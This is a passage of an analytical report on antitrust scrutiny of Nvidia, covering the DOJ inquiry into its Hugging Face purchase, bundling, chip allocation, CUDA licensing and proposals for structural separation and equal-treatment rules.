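On 28 October 2026 Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department was asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department and Nvidia declined to comment, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

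Neither question depends on Hugging Face competing with Nvidia's chip business. The department seems to be examining Hugging Face as a route to customers, so a promise to keep selling or hosting wouldn't be a complete answer. 鲍 reports no sign that President Trump is involved and notes that career staff often continue such inquiries from one administration to the next. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and the department may still let the deal proceed.

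MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that Nvidia's promise to keep Hugging Face hardware-neutral will become the central issue in both American and European reviews. Hugging Face's revenue is probably too small to require a review by the European Commission, so a national authority might have to refer the case, as happened with Run:ai. The Commission's reasons for clearing the Run:ai acquisition would help Nvidia less here, because Run:ai had a weak position and supported only Nvidia's GPUs, while Hugging Face is the leading site of its kind and works with many companies' chips.

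In October, Nvidia expected its purchase of Hugging Face to close in the first half of 2027, and it had not closed by early December. Until it does, Hugging Face remains a separate company, and Nvidia can't lawfully take control of it.

### Which promises outsiders could check

| Promise or concern | Could outsiders notice a breach? | What could they do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mellanox: no bundling in China | Customers would know, but might be afraid to complain | Report it to the authority that set the condition |
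| Slurm: open source | Yes, immediately | Continue from the last open version |
| Slurm: equal support for all hardware | Mostly, by comparing when support for each chip arrives | Write and distribute the missing code themselves |
| Hugging Face: no requirement to use Nvidia's hardware | Yes, by deploying a model on other chips | Publicise it or leave |
| Hugging Face: fair ranking and default choices | Only by repeated testing, unless Nvidia publishes the rules | Little, because Nvidia has made no specific promise |
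| Hugging Face: keeping usage data from Nvidia's sales and investment teams | Hardly at all | Little, for the same reason |

Nvidia has the least reason to break the promises that are easiest to check. Requiring Nvidia's hardware on Hugging Face would cause an immediate scandal and drive away the developers who make the site valuable, but the public would probably never learn if Nvidia passed usage data to a sales team.

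noze also stresses that Nvidia made its commitments in a blog post. American consumer-protection law can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception, but a lab that dropped in the search results would struggle to prove that Nvidia had promised it anything. Nor does the blog post give an end date, name anyone to hear complaints or tell AMD what it can demand.

A merger settlement could supply these things. When Google bought Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, the European Commission made it promise in 2020 to store users' health data separately from the data it uses for advertising. That promise lasts ten years, and an independent trustee monitors Google's systems. A similar arrangement for Hugging Face could keep data on customers' hardware choices, and their private models, away from the rest of Nvidia. A trustee could inspect access records, which outside developers can't.

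Ranking is harder to supervise because Hugging Face has to change its formula when people learn to manipulate it. An authority could require Nvidia to explain each important change to a trustee and test whether Nemotron or models tuned for Nvidia's GPUs gained from it. For automatic routing, it could require a simple published rule, such as choosing the cheapest partner that meets a set speed. Anyone with an account could then send the same request many times and check the result.

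## Competition law on bundling, allocation and exclusivity

When Nvidia buys a company, a competition authority can object to what Nvidia might do afterwards. Outside mergers, the authority has to show that Nvidia has already broken the law, and being large or charging high prices isn't enough. Critics mainly allege that Nvidia bundles its accelerators with networking equipment, favours loyal buyers when chips are scarce, puts pressure on customers who also buy from competitors, and uses CUDA's licence to keep programs off other companies' chips.

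### The legal tests

Section 2 of the US Sherman Act forbids monopolisation. Under the Supreme Court's *Grinnell* decision of 1966, a plaintiff must prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by some means other than a better product, business skill or luck. In the *Microsoft* case of 2001, a federal appeals court divided the second requirement into steps. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition, and the company can then offer a legitimate business reason. If it does, the plaintiff must rebut the reason or show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

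Article 102 of the EU treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position. European courts normally presume dominance at a market share of 50 percent. American courts usually require a higher share, and in an influential 1945 judgment the court doubted that 60 percent was enough. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, in a total that includes the TPUs Google uses itself. Nvidia's share would be much higher if a court excluded chips that companies make for their own use, so Nvidia would probably contest the market definition in an American case. It would have less to gain from that in Europe, where the Commission already considered it likely to be dominant when reviewing the Run:ai deal.

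Neither US nor EU competition law forbids a supplier to compete with its customers, so Nvidia could open a public cloud, but it would have to be more careful about prices in Europe. If it charged other clouds so much for GPUs that they couldn't match its own cloud's rental prices, it could breach Article 102. The US Supreme Court rejected such claims in *linkLine* (2009) against suppliers that have no duty to sell to their competitors and don't set their own retail prices below cost.

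The tests differ for each kind of conduct:

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tying | The products are separate, the seller has power over the first, buyers must take the second to get it, and this affects a substantial amount of trade | The products are separate, the seller is dominant in the first, buyers can't get it alone, and the tie tends to exclude competitors without a good reason |
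| Exclusive dealing | The contracts close off a substantial part of the market, often 40 percent or more | Courts presume abuse, but if the company offers evidence against it, the Commission must analyse the effects |
| Loyalty discounts | Usually lawful if prices stay above cost | Unlawful if they can exclude an equally efficient competitor |
| Refusal to supply | Nearly always lawful, with a narrow exception for ending a profitable arrangement in order to hurt a competitor | Unlawful if the input is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition from the buyer, and the supplier has no good reason |
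| Discrimination | Not a breach of section 2 in itself, though a separate law limits price differences on goods | Unlawful if it puts some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage |

### Bundling networking with accelerators

In August 2024, The Information reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they bought accelerators from AMD or Intel. In December, Reuters reported that the European Commission was asking customers and competitors whether Nvidia bundled its products. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

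A tying case would first have to show that accelerators and networking are separate products. This is easy for the equipment that connects servers. In 2024 Meta described two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia GPUs each, one using Nvidia's InfiniBand network and the other using Arista's Ethernet switches. Showing separateness is harder for NVLink, because Nvidia designs each rack of GPUs as one computer and customers can't buy a substitute NVLink switch from anyone else. In the *Microsoft* case, the appeals court refused to condemn the integration of platform software without first weighing its benefits, and Nvidia would want similar treatment for its racks.

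Nvidia doesn't have to refuse to sell the products separately to cause harm. A discount for buying both can have the same effect. Suppose a customer would pay $100 million for accelerators and $15 million for networking if it bought them separately, and the networking costs Nvidia $5 million to make. One test, which a US appeals court adopted in *PeaceHealth* (2007), subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that faces competition:

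| Discount for buying both | Networking price after the discount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | $9 million | Above cost, so a competitor with the same costs could match it |
| $12 million | $3 million | Below cost, so the competitor would lose money |

The second discount is about 10 percent of the whole order, but a company that sells only networking would have to cut its price by 80 percent to match it. Another US appeals court condemned bundled discounts without requiring such a test, so the outcome could depend on where a plaintiff sued.

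Nvidia says it supports open industry standards and lets customers combine its products with other companies' equipment. Meta's Arista cluster and Amazon's use of its own network to connect Nvidia's GPUs support this, but Meta and Amazon are two of Nvidia's most powerful customers. The best evidence would be the prices and delivery dates Nvidia quoted to smaller clouds for the same GPUs with and without its networking. If customers without Nvidia's networking paid more for their GPUs or waited longer, Nvidia would have to explain why. Engineering tests could show whether it had a technical reason to sell the products together.

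### Who gets scarce chips

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that American officials were looking into whether Nvidia gave better supply and prices to customers who used only its technology or bought its complete systems. Earlier that year, Jonathan Ross, then head of Groq, had told the Wall Street Journal that customers were afraid Nvidia would deliver their chips late if it learned they were talking to Groq. Ross, who later joined Nvidia as part of the Groq deal, was then a competitor repeating what customers had told him, so his account is weak evidence of what Nvidia did and somewhat better evidence of what its customers feared.

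In the interview with Patel, Huang said that Nvidia starts allocation by working with customers on forecasts, because data centres take a long time to build. Customers then have to place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders "first in, first out". If a customer's data centre isn't ready, he said, Nvidia may serve someone else first to keep its own output moving. Huang rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia deliberately spread its chips among clouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda. He also denied a well-known story that Elon Musk and Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, had begged him for GPUs over dinner, saying that they did have dinner but "they just had to place an order".

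Huang said Nvidia never allocates chips by selling them to the highest bidder, a practice he called bad business. He said the company keeps to its quoted price even if demand then goes "through the roof".

The law doesn't require suppliers to fill orders in the order they arrive, and an American supplier can generally choose its customers. The EU's Court of Justice considered rationing in a case from the 1973 oil crisis, when BP cut deliveries to ABG, a Dutch buyer, more sharply than to its regular customers. The Commission called this an abuse, but the court annulled the decision in 1978 because ABG had become only an occasional customer. Nvidia could probably use the same argument to justify putting long-standing customers ahead of new ones.

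Rewarding customers for avoiding Nvidia's competitors is much riskier. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), an Ohio newspaper refused to carry advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station, and the US Supreme Court held that this was an attempt to monopolise. A supplier that delivers chips only to customers who agree not to buy from AMD is doing something similar. In a shortage, imposing this condition would cost Nvidia almost nothing, because it could sell the chips to other customers.

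Delivery records could show whether Nvidia follows Huang's rule. Suppose that it can ship one batch a month, starting in April, and has four orders of the same size:

| Customer | Order placed | Site ready | Also buys from AMD | Delivery under Huang's rule | Actual delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | April | No | April | April |
| B | Early February | April | Yes | May | June |
| C | Late February | June | Yes | June | July |
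| D | March | April | No | July | May |

In this invented example, D gets its chips two months early, and the two customers who also buy from AMD each wait an extra month. Four orders are too few to show why, because D might have wanted a different cooling system that happened to be in stock. If the same pattern appeared in hundreds of orders, after allowing for size, location and product, it would be hard to explain innocently.

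Even perfect delivery records might not show favouritism that occurred before customers placed their orders. Huang has said that forecasting comes before the purchase order. Nvidia could encourage one customer to order 50,000 GPUs, tell another to expect only 5,000, and then deliver both orders strictly in sequence. Investigators would therefore also need the forecasts, the orders that Nvidia declined or reduced, and staff messages about them.

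### Pressure on customers who buy from competitors

Nvidia wouldn't need to threaten late delivery if it could achieve the same result with rebates. The closest precedent is Intel, which the European Commission fined €1.06 billion in 2009, mainly for rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all of their processors from it rather than from its competitor AMD. After 15 years of litigation, the Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 that the Commission had failed to prove that those rebates could exclude an equally efficient competitor.

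The test in that case depends on how much of a customer's demand a competitor can realistically win. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 accelerators at $30,000 each, and 80 of them have to be Nvidia's because its tenants use CUDA. Nvidia offers 5 percent off everything if the company buys all 100 from it:

1. Buying everything from Nvidia costs $2.85 million.
2. Buying only the 80 costs $2.4 million, because the company loses the rebate.
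3. That leaves $450,000 for the other 20, or $22,500 each.

AMD would have to charge 25 percent less than Nvidia's list price for an equivalent chip to match a 5 percent rebate. But at a gross margin of 75 percent, the chip costs Nvidia only $7,500 to make. A competitor with the same costs could sell at $22,500 and make a good profit, so the rebate passes the test. It would fail only if it exceeded 15 percent, or 7.5 percent if AMD could compete for only ten of the chips. Nvidia's high margins make this kind of case against its prices weak, and investigators would probably find evidence of threats about delivery or support more useful.

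Nvidia responded to the reports in 2024 by saying that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Its biggest customers do have a choice, since OpenAI and Meta have both turned to other accelerators while still buying enormous quantities from Nvidia. But their experience doesn't show how Nvidia treats a neocloud that wants to offer AMD's accelerators, because a neocloud can't threaten to make its own chips. Testimony from companies that considered AMD and then changed their minds would be more useful, especially if they recorded their reasons at the time.

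One public exclusivity condition is in Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio site, which must use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. American courts would ask how much of the market this closes to competitors. By the figures Huang gave Stratechery, equipment for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion to $180 billion. If OpenAI bought it over five years, it would spend roughly $30 billion to $36 billion a year, equal to 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's current data-centre sales and a smaller share of the whole market. In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year exclusive contract for coal because it covered less than 1 percent of the relevant market.

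Nvidia also has an obvious reason for the condition, since it is taking on up to $105 billion of risk and could more easily find a use for its own hardware if OpenAI defaulted. The Ohio contract alone would therefore make a weak case. But courts can consider the combined effect of many similar contracts, which could be large if Nvidia asked every cloud it supported for the same condition. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that the financing for neoclouds might expose Nvidia to a lawsuit over anticompetitive practices. To judge the risk of a lawsuit, an authority would need to see the neocloud contracts, including any right for Nvidia to approve tenants.

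### CUDA's licence

CUDA's licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's tools "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The clause is aimed at translation layers, programs that convert finished CUDA software to run on another company's GPU. ZLUDA, an open-source project that AMD once funded, does this for AMD's GPUs. The clause had been in the online version of the licence since 2021 but attracted wide attention only in 2024, when a developer noticed it in the files that come with CUDA.

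The clause covers the output of Nvidia's compiler, not the code a programmer wrote, so it restricts less than many headlines suggested. AMD's conversion tool and SCALE, a compiler from the British start-up Spectral Compute, both start from the programmer's own code and don't need to reverse-engineer Nvidia's compiler output. A lab that wrote its own kernels can use these tools. The clause matters much more to an engineering company that bought a finished CUDA program and has no source code to convert.

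The French competition authority raised the question of dependence on CUDA in its opinion on generative AI (Autorité de la concurrence, 2024). The opinion treats specialised chips as one of the high barriers to entry, and its web summary mentions Nvidia's GPUs in combination with CUDA. Heise's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* reports that "the risk of abuse by chip suppliers" is the first competition risk on the authority's list. EEDesignIt's *Sacré bleu! Nvidia, France, and Antitrust* gives the authority's examples as price fixing, production restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination. The opinion described these as risks for the sector and did not find that Nvidia had done any of them.

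Huang's general defence is that developers choose CUDA for its reliability and reach, and that Nvidia also contributes to Triton, a more portable alternative. This is a good answer to complaints about CUDA's popularity, which is not an abuse, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia needs to forbid translation. Nvidia could argue that it funded CUDA for 20 years and has no duty to help competitors use the results, and American law on refusal to supply would strongly support it.

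However, a licence term can be unlawful even when the company owns the software. Microsoft argued otherwise about Windows in 2001, and the appeals court replied that owning something, such as a baseball bat, doesn't excuse what one does with it. European law may also limit the clause. The EU's software directive allows people to decompile a program when this is necessary to make an independently written program work with it, and it overrides contracts that say otherwise. Whether that covers a translation layer for a competing GPU is unsettled.

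An authority would also have to show that the clause affects competition. ZLUDA still exists, and if its main problems are bugs and slow kernels, removing the clause would change little. The case would be stronger if companies had rejected a translator that worked well because their lawyers advised against using it. Nvidia's internal messages from 2021 would help show why it added the clause. Investigators could measure how much CUDA software customers have only in compiled form, since the clause hardly matters for the rest.

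### Where the inquiries stand

Much of what the public knows about these inquiries comes from people who didn't want to be named:

| Authority | What officials have said publicly | What unnamed sources have told journalists |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | It declined to comment on its antitrust questions in October 2026 | An inquiry that began under President Biden covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips |
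| French competition authority | It is investigating Nvidia and was near the end in July 2026 | It was preparing charges as early as the summer of 2024 |
| European Commission | By July 2024 it had asked Nvidia questions, but only preliminary ones | It asked customers and competitors about bundling later that year |

The American inquiry also covers whether Nvidia pressured buyers, according to Stan, who relayed a Reuters report. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) described the inquiry in late October as continuing alongside the questions about Hugging Face. Nvidia disputed a September 2024 Bloomberg report that the Justice Department had sent it a subpoena, saying it had checked with the department and had not received one. It may have received a different kind of formal request.

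The Justice Department's antitrust inquiry is easy to confuse with its work on chip smuggling. In November the news site Semafor reported that three of the department's proceedings could affect Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation, according to Seyfferth's article on the German site Dr. Web, *Semafor: US-Justiz ermittelt auch kartellrechtlich gegen Nvidia* (2026). The subpoena that ABC News reported on 2 December, citing unnamed sources, concerns smuggling (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026).

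In a television discussion of export controls on 6 December, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang. He said it had investigations into the company "because of who they are and other companies that they deal with" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*). His statement doesn't clear Nvidia of the antitrust allegations, because the department nearly always brings monopolisation cases as civil suits, which don't require proof of a crime.

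The French authority has said more in public. It raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of a wider inquiry into cloud computing, which later became a case about Nvidia. The authority's president, Benoît Cœuré, confirmed the investigation to Reuters in July 2024, heise reported. Two years later, the authority's chief investigator, Umberto Berkani, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation", but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

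When an investigation ends under French procedure, Berkani's staff can recommend dropping the case or send the company formal charges. If charged, Nvidia could reply in writing and at a hearing, and a separate board would decide. The case was still open at the end of October. On 4 December the authority co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition officials in Paris about key inputs for AI. The announcement, Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doesn't mention Nvidia.

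China's case is the most advanced in Asia and concerns both the conditions on the Mellanox merger and Chinese antimonopoly law. Nvidia has also disclosed that regulators in South Korea, Britain and elsewhere have asked about its GPU sales and how it allocates supply. Such requests are common for a company of its size and don't mean that a case will follow.

France's competition authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual sales, which would be about $21.6 billion on Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2026. Fines are usually far smaller. The authority fined Apple a record €1.1 billion in 2020, and a Paris court later cut that by about two-thirds. The US Justice Department can't impose a fine in a civil monopolisation case, but it can ask a court to forbid particular contract terms or, in extreme cases, to break up the company. Under US law, customers and competitors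 can also sue, and they can recover three times their losses if they prove that a violation harmed them.

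## Proposals to keep suppliers out of their customers' markets

Competition authorities act one case at a time, usually after a supplier has done harm. Some legislators and scholars want rules that apply in advance. The strictest would stop a company from owning both a supplier and a business that competes with the supplier's customers, while the lightest would make Nvidia's own promises enforceable.

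### Structural separation

*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) makes the best-known modern case for structural separation, which means forbidding one company to own two related businesses. Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, writes about online platforms that compete with companies that depend on them. Separation removes the conflict of interest this creates.

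In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, Ramzanali (2025) lists Khan's other reasons for separation. It stops a dominant company from using profits from one market to take over another, makes an industry more resilient and diverse, and limits private power. It is also easier to administer than a rule requiring fair treatment, which may force an authority to judge thousands of business decisions rather than check who owns what.

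Railways were an early example of suppliers competing with their customers. In Pennsylvania around 1900, a few railways owned most of the mines that produced anthracite, a hard coal, and also carried coal for independent mines. Charging every mine the same freight price doesn't protect the independent mines in this situation. In a hypothetical example, coal sells for $5 a ton, mining costs $2.50, and moving the coal costs the railway $1. If the railway charges every mine $3 for freight, an independent mine loses 50 cents a ton. The railway's own mine loses the same amount, but the railway makes $2 on the freight, for a total profit of $1.50. Independent mines also complained that railways kept scarce coal wagons for themselves.

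In 1906 Congress passed the commodities clause, which forbade railways to carry goods across state lines if they had produced or owned those goods. It exempted timber and whatever the railways needed for their own operations. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. The government needed another decade of lawsuits to close most of that loophole.

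AT&T's limits came from antitrust settlements. In 1956 it agreed to stay out of nearly every business except regulated communications, which kept it from selling computers. After AT&T broke up in 1984, its former local telephone companies could not offer long-distance calls, make equipment or sell information services. They controlled the lines every long-distance company needed, so they could have favoured a long-distance business of their own.

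Competition in long-distance calls and equipment grew, but the court had to decide which new services the local companies could offer, and an exemption could take years. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated in 1997 that regulatory delays to voice mail had cost Americans more than $1 billion a year. Congress replaced the court's limits on the local companies in 1996.

In *Structural Antitrust Relief Against Digital Platforms* (2024), the American antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp recommends separation only as a last resort. He thinks a court that finds a violation should first order the company to stop the harmful conduct, since this causes less unintended harm. If an order isn't enough, the court can require the company to make its product work with competitors' products. In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, he warns that breaking up a company with large economies of scale or strong network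 effects can leave parts that can't compete.

Khan and Hovenkamp disagree less than they seem to, because Khan mainly discusses rules for whole industries, while Hovenkamp discusses what a court should do about one offender. Hovenkamp's warning is a good argument against splitting CUDA from Nvidia's chips, because engineers design the two together. It doesn't work well against a rule forbidding Nvidia to open a large public cloud, since Nvidia doesn't have one to break up.

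### Where current proposals draw the line

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, proposes the broadest separation. In October 2026, her office published *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, which would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The plan would also prohibit cross-equity stakes and exclusive bundling deals. In December, Jayapal said Amazon would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026). The proposal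 is only a framework so far and doesn't define "AI company".

Ramzanali, who works on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, proposes separating public cloud services from the AI models and applications that run on them. The separated companies could not share staff or directors. The rule would not cover computers that a company runs for its own use. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain from a split, partly because some customers hesitate to buy cloud services from a competitor.

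The draft *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders would separate AI businesses, including AI chips, from all other businesses. Companies would have 90 days to comply, which is hardly realistic given that AT&T's break-up took two years. An AI company could have both chip and model businesses but could not own shares in other businesses or finance them. Nvidia would have to give up its gaming business, even though gaming and data-centre GPUs share much of their technology. The draft would also give the government half of each large AI company's shares.

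A narrower option is to bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, includes it in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*. The ban would end Nvidia's conflict of interest in supplying competing labs while owning different stakes in them. But the labs would lose a large investor, which would most hurt those without a rich parent company.

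None of these proposals fits Nvidia closely. Read literally, they would probably have these effects:

| Proposal | Could Nvidia keep Nemotron? | Could it open a public cloud? | Could it keep its shares in model labs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| Ramzanali | Yes, if it had no public cloud | Only if it gave up Nemotron | Unclear |
| Sanders | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
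| AI Now's option on investments | Yes | Yes | No |

A neocloud worried about competing with its supplier would get little help from these proposals. Jayapal and Ramzanali focus on companies such as Amazon that combine clouds with models, whereas a neocloud would want a rule separating chips from clouds. Applying that rule to every company would force Google and Amazon to split off their chip businesses, which are Nvidia's strongest competition. The rule could apply only to companies with a dominant share of chip sales, but Nvidia would then contest the definition of the market.

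Senator Elizabeth Warren has also raised the possibility of splitting up Nvidia, without saying how the company would be divided. "Maybe we'd like to see these guys broken up," she told CNBC in December, as quoted in The News International's *Could Nvidia be broken up?* (2026). She was talking about alleged chip smuggling, not competition with customers. Curi's *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (2026) reports that she is about to take over the Senate Banking Committee. That committee handles export controls, but antitrust law belongs to the Judiciary Committee.

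### When a ban harms buyers

In 2021 a House committee approved Jayapal's Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped the largest online platforms from owning businesses that gave them a conflict of interest, but Congress never passed it. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) uses an economic model to examine what such a ban would do.

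In the model, a platform can host other sellers, sell its own product, or do both. Many ordinary sellers offer a standard product, and one innovative seller offers a better one. The platform sets the commission that sellers pay, and buyers can go to a seller directly if the commission is too high.

A simplified example with a fixed commission of 15 shows the main effect. Every version of the product costs 60 to make. The standard version is worth 100 to a buyer, and competition pushes its price down to 75, so the buyer gains 25. The innovative seller's version is worth 120, so that seller can charge just under 95 and win every sale.

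The platform then adds its own version, worth 110. It won't charge less than 75, because each sale costs it 60 in production and 15 in lost commission. At 75 the buyer would gain 35, so the innovative seller has to cut its price to 85. A ban on the platform's version would return the price to 95.

However, the platform could earn more by hiding the innovative seller. It would then compete only with the standard product and could charge 85, for a profit of 25. It could also copy the better version, which would push the innovative seller's profit to zero. A seller that expected this wouldn't develop the better version.

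| Rule | Innovative seller earns | Buyer gains | Platform earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform may not sell its own version | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| No rule, and the platform hides the innovative seller | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The platform may sell its own version but may not hide or copy the seller's | 10 | 35 | 15 |

The narrower rule is best for buyers in this example, and Hagiu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the cases they consider most realistic. A ban can also backfire if the platform responds by dropping outside sellers and selling only its own products. But a ban gives the innovative seller the most to gain from a better product, so it looks better where outside innovation matters more than low prices today.

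Other models produce different results. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, find conditions under which a platform that hosts sellers and also sells its own products may harm consumers as well as sellers. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, find that competing platforms add their own products mainly to attract buyers, not to displace sellers.

These economic models apply to Nvidia best on Hugging Face, which lists Nemotron beside other developers' AI models. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the narrower rule would stop it from demoting competing models in search results or using private data to copy them, while users would still have access to Nemotron. The economic models apply less well to an Nvidia-run cloud, because during a shortage such a cloud would not increase the total supply of GPUs, so rental prices would be unlikely to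 fall.

### Open interfaces

*Essential Platforms* (Guggenberger, 2020) proposes remedies in two stages. Authorities would first forbid a dominant platform from discriminating or favouring itself. After giving the company time to recover its investment, they would force it to make its platform work with competitors' platforms.

The simplest step would be for Nvidia to drop the licence clause that bars translating compiled CUDA programs to run on other companies' chips. A stricter rule could require Nvidia to document how CUDA and its libraries behave in enough detail for AMD to build a compatible version. Nvidia could also publish the NVLink specification and license it on equal terms, so that other companies could make switches for Nvidia's GPUs.

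A requirement to document interfaces is hard to enforce. Microsoft agreed to document some of its communication protocols when it settled its American antitrust case in 2002, but the work went so badly that the court extended its supervision until 2011. Nvidia releases new hardware about once a year, so a rival could receive accurate documents for a chip that was nearly obsolete. Freezing the interface would solve that problem but stop Nvidia from improving the interface.

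Access to technology may also do little if the dominant company still controls the customers. The 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, most of them for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that the licensing increased innovation in other industries but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T kept buying from its own manufacturing division. By the same reasoning, open CUDA documentation would help AMD more if customers could buy from AMD without worrying about their Nvidia deliveries.

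### Pricing software separately

IBM's decision to charge separately for software is the closest precedent for a rule that changes how a supplier sells without breaking it up. Until 1969 IBM's customers paid one price for a computer, its programs, training and help from IBM's engineers. In June of that year IBM announced separate prices for most of these services and for some programs, and cut its equipment prices by 3 percent. It still included the operating system with the machine.

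Suppose a customer was paying IBM $100,000 a month and using one of its database programs. An independent company offered a similar program for $800 a month. Before the change, buying it would have raised the customer's bill to $100,800, because IBM's program was already in the price. After the change, the machine cost $97,000 a month. If IBM charged $1,000 a month for its program, the customer could save $200 a month by choosing the independent company's program instead.

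The independent software industry grew quickly in the 1970s, but it had started before IBM's decision, and the spread of computers would have helped it anyway. IBM acted at least partly because of antitrust law. It announced in December 1968 that it would change its prices, a month before the Justice Department sued it for monopolisation. The department dropped the case in 1982.

Separate prices would matter most for Nvidia's specialised libraries. An outside developer may not write a better library for, say, drug discovery if Nvidia is likely to give one away. If Nvidia charged for its library and cut the price of its GPUs to compensate, the developer could compete. The rule would make little difference to Megatron Core and Nvidia's other open software, which anyone can already copy and improve.

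The best objection to making Nvidia charge for its libraries is that another copy costs almost nothing to supply, so a charge discourages use without saving anything. Start-ups would notice the charge most. Nvidia could also get around the rule by setting a very low price, as IBM could have done by charging $1 for its database program. To prevent that, an authority would have to decide what each library should cost.

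### Equal treatment

Ramzanali divides equal-treatment rules into a duty to serve everyone who asks and a duty not to discriminate between customers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied such rules to railways and required them to publish their prices. In 2021 members of Congress proposed similar rules for large online platforms, but Congress did not pass them.

Nvidia would have to publish its prices for each order size and delivery date and explain any exception. If it ran a cloud, its own orders would go into the same queue as everyone else's. The authority would also have to check that Nvidia's cloud could make a profit while paying what its competitors paid for chips. Charging the cloud the same price would not be enough, because Nvidia would be paying itself, as railways did when they carried coal from their own mines.

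A duty to serve everyone is hard to apply during a shortage. Suppose two clouds each need 75,000 GPUs and Nvidia has 100,000. If it divides them in proportion to orders, each cloud gets 50,000. But if one orders 150,000, twice what it needs, it gets about 66,700 and the other gets about 33,300. Requiring large deposits would discourage inflated orders but favour the richest customers. Filling orders in sequence, as Huang says Nvidia does, avoids the problem but leaves newcomers waiting.

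A rule requiring equal treatment could also hurt small cloud providers. Nvidia gives some of them guarantees that it doesn't offer everyone, and a strict version of the rule might force it to withdraw that help or offer the same terms to Amazon. Publishing prices would stop the secret discounts that sometimes make computing cheaper.

Congress has considered a priority rule for chips for a different purpose. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers meet American demand for advanced processors before selling them abroad. According to PYMNTS, Nvidia's spokesperson said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and called the bill an attempt "to solve a problem that does not exist." The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out. Such a rule would put American buyers ahead of foreign ones, but Nvidia could still favour one American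 cloud over another.

### Barriers around customers' plans

An information barrier would let Nvidia use what it learns from a customer to serve that customer but not to compete with it. Cloud providers tell Nvidia where they will build and how many GPUs they expect to need, AI labs show its engineers unreleased models, and companies that use NVLink Fusion may reveal how their own chips work.

Broadcom supplied chips for a type of data-centre switch to two competitors, Brocade and Cisco. When Broadcom bought Brocade in 2017, the US Federal Trade Commission required it to keep Cisco's confidential information away from the Brocade business, with an outside monitor to check that it did.

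Nvidia would need different barriers for different kinds of information. Engineers who speed up a lab's software should be able to tell Nvidia's chip designers which operations are slow, because this can improve the next GPU for everyone, but they should not tell the Nemotron team how the lab's next model works. Nvidia's chip designers should not receive details of Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia could give each group separate files and staff, record who opens a file, and make engineers wait before moving to a team that competes with a customer they helped.

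Information barriers would be weakest among senior management. Huang has dozens of direct reports and prefers to discuss problems with many of them at once, so someone who knows a customer's plans may be in the room when Nvidia decides which market to enter. Nvidia could exclude such people from the decision, but it can't easily exclude its chief executive. Barriers also don't prevent favouritism that requires no secret information, such as delivering late to a competitor.

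### Binding commitments

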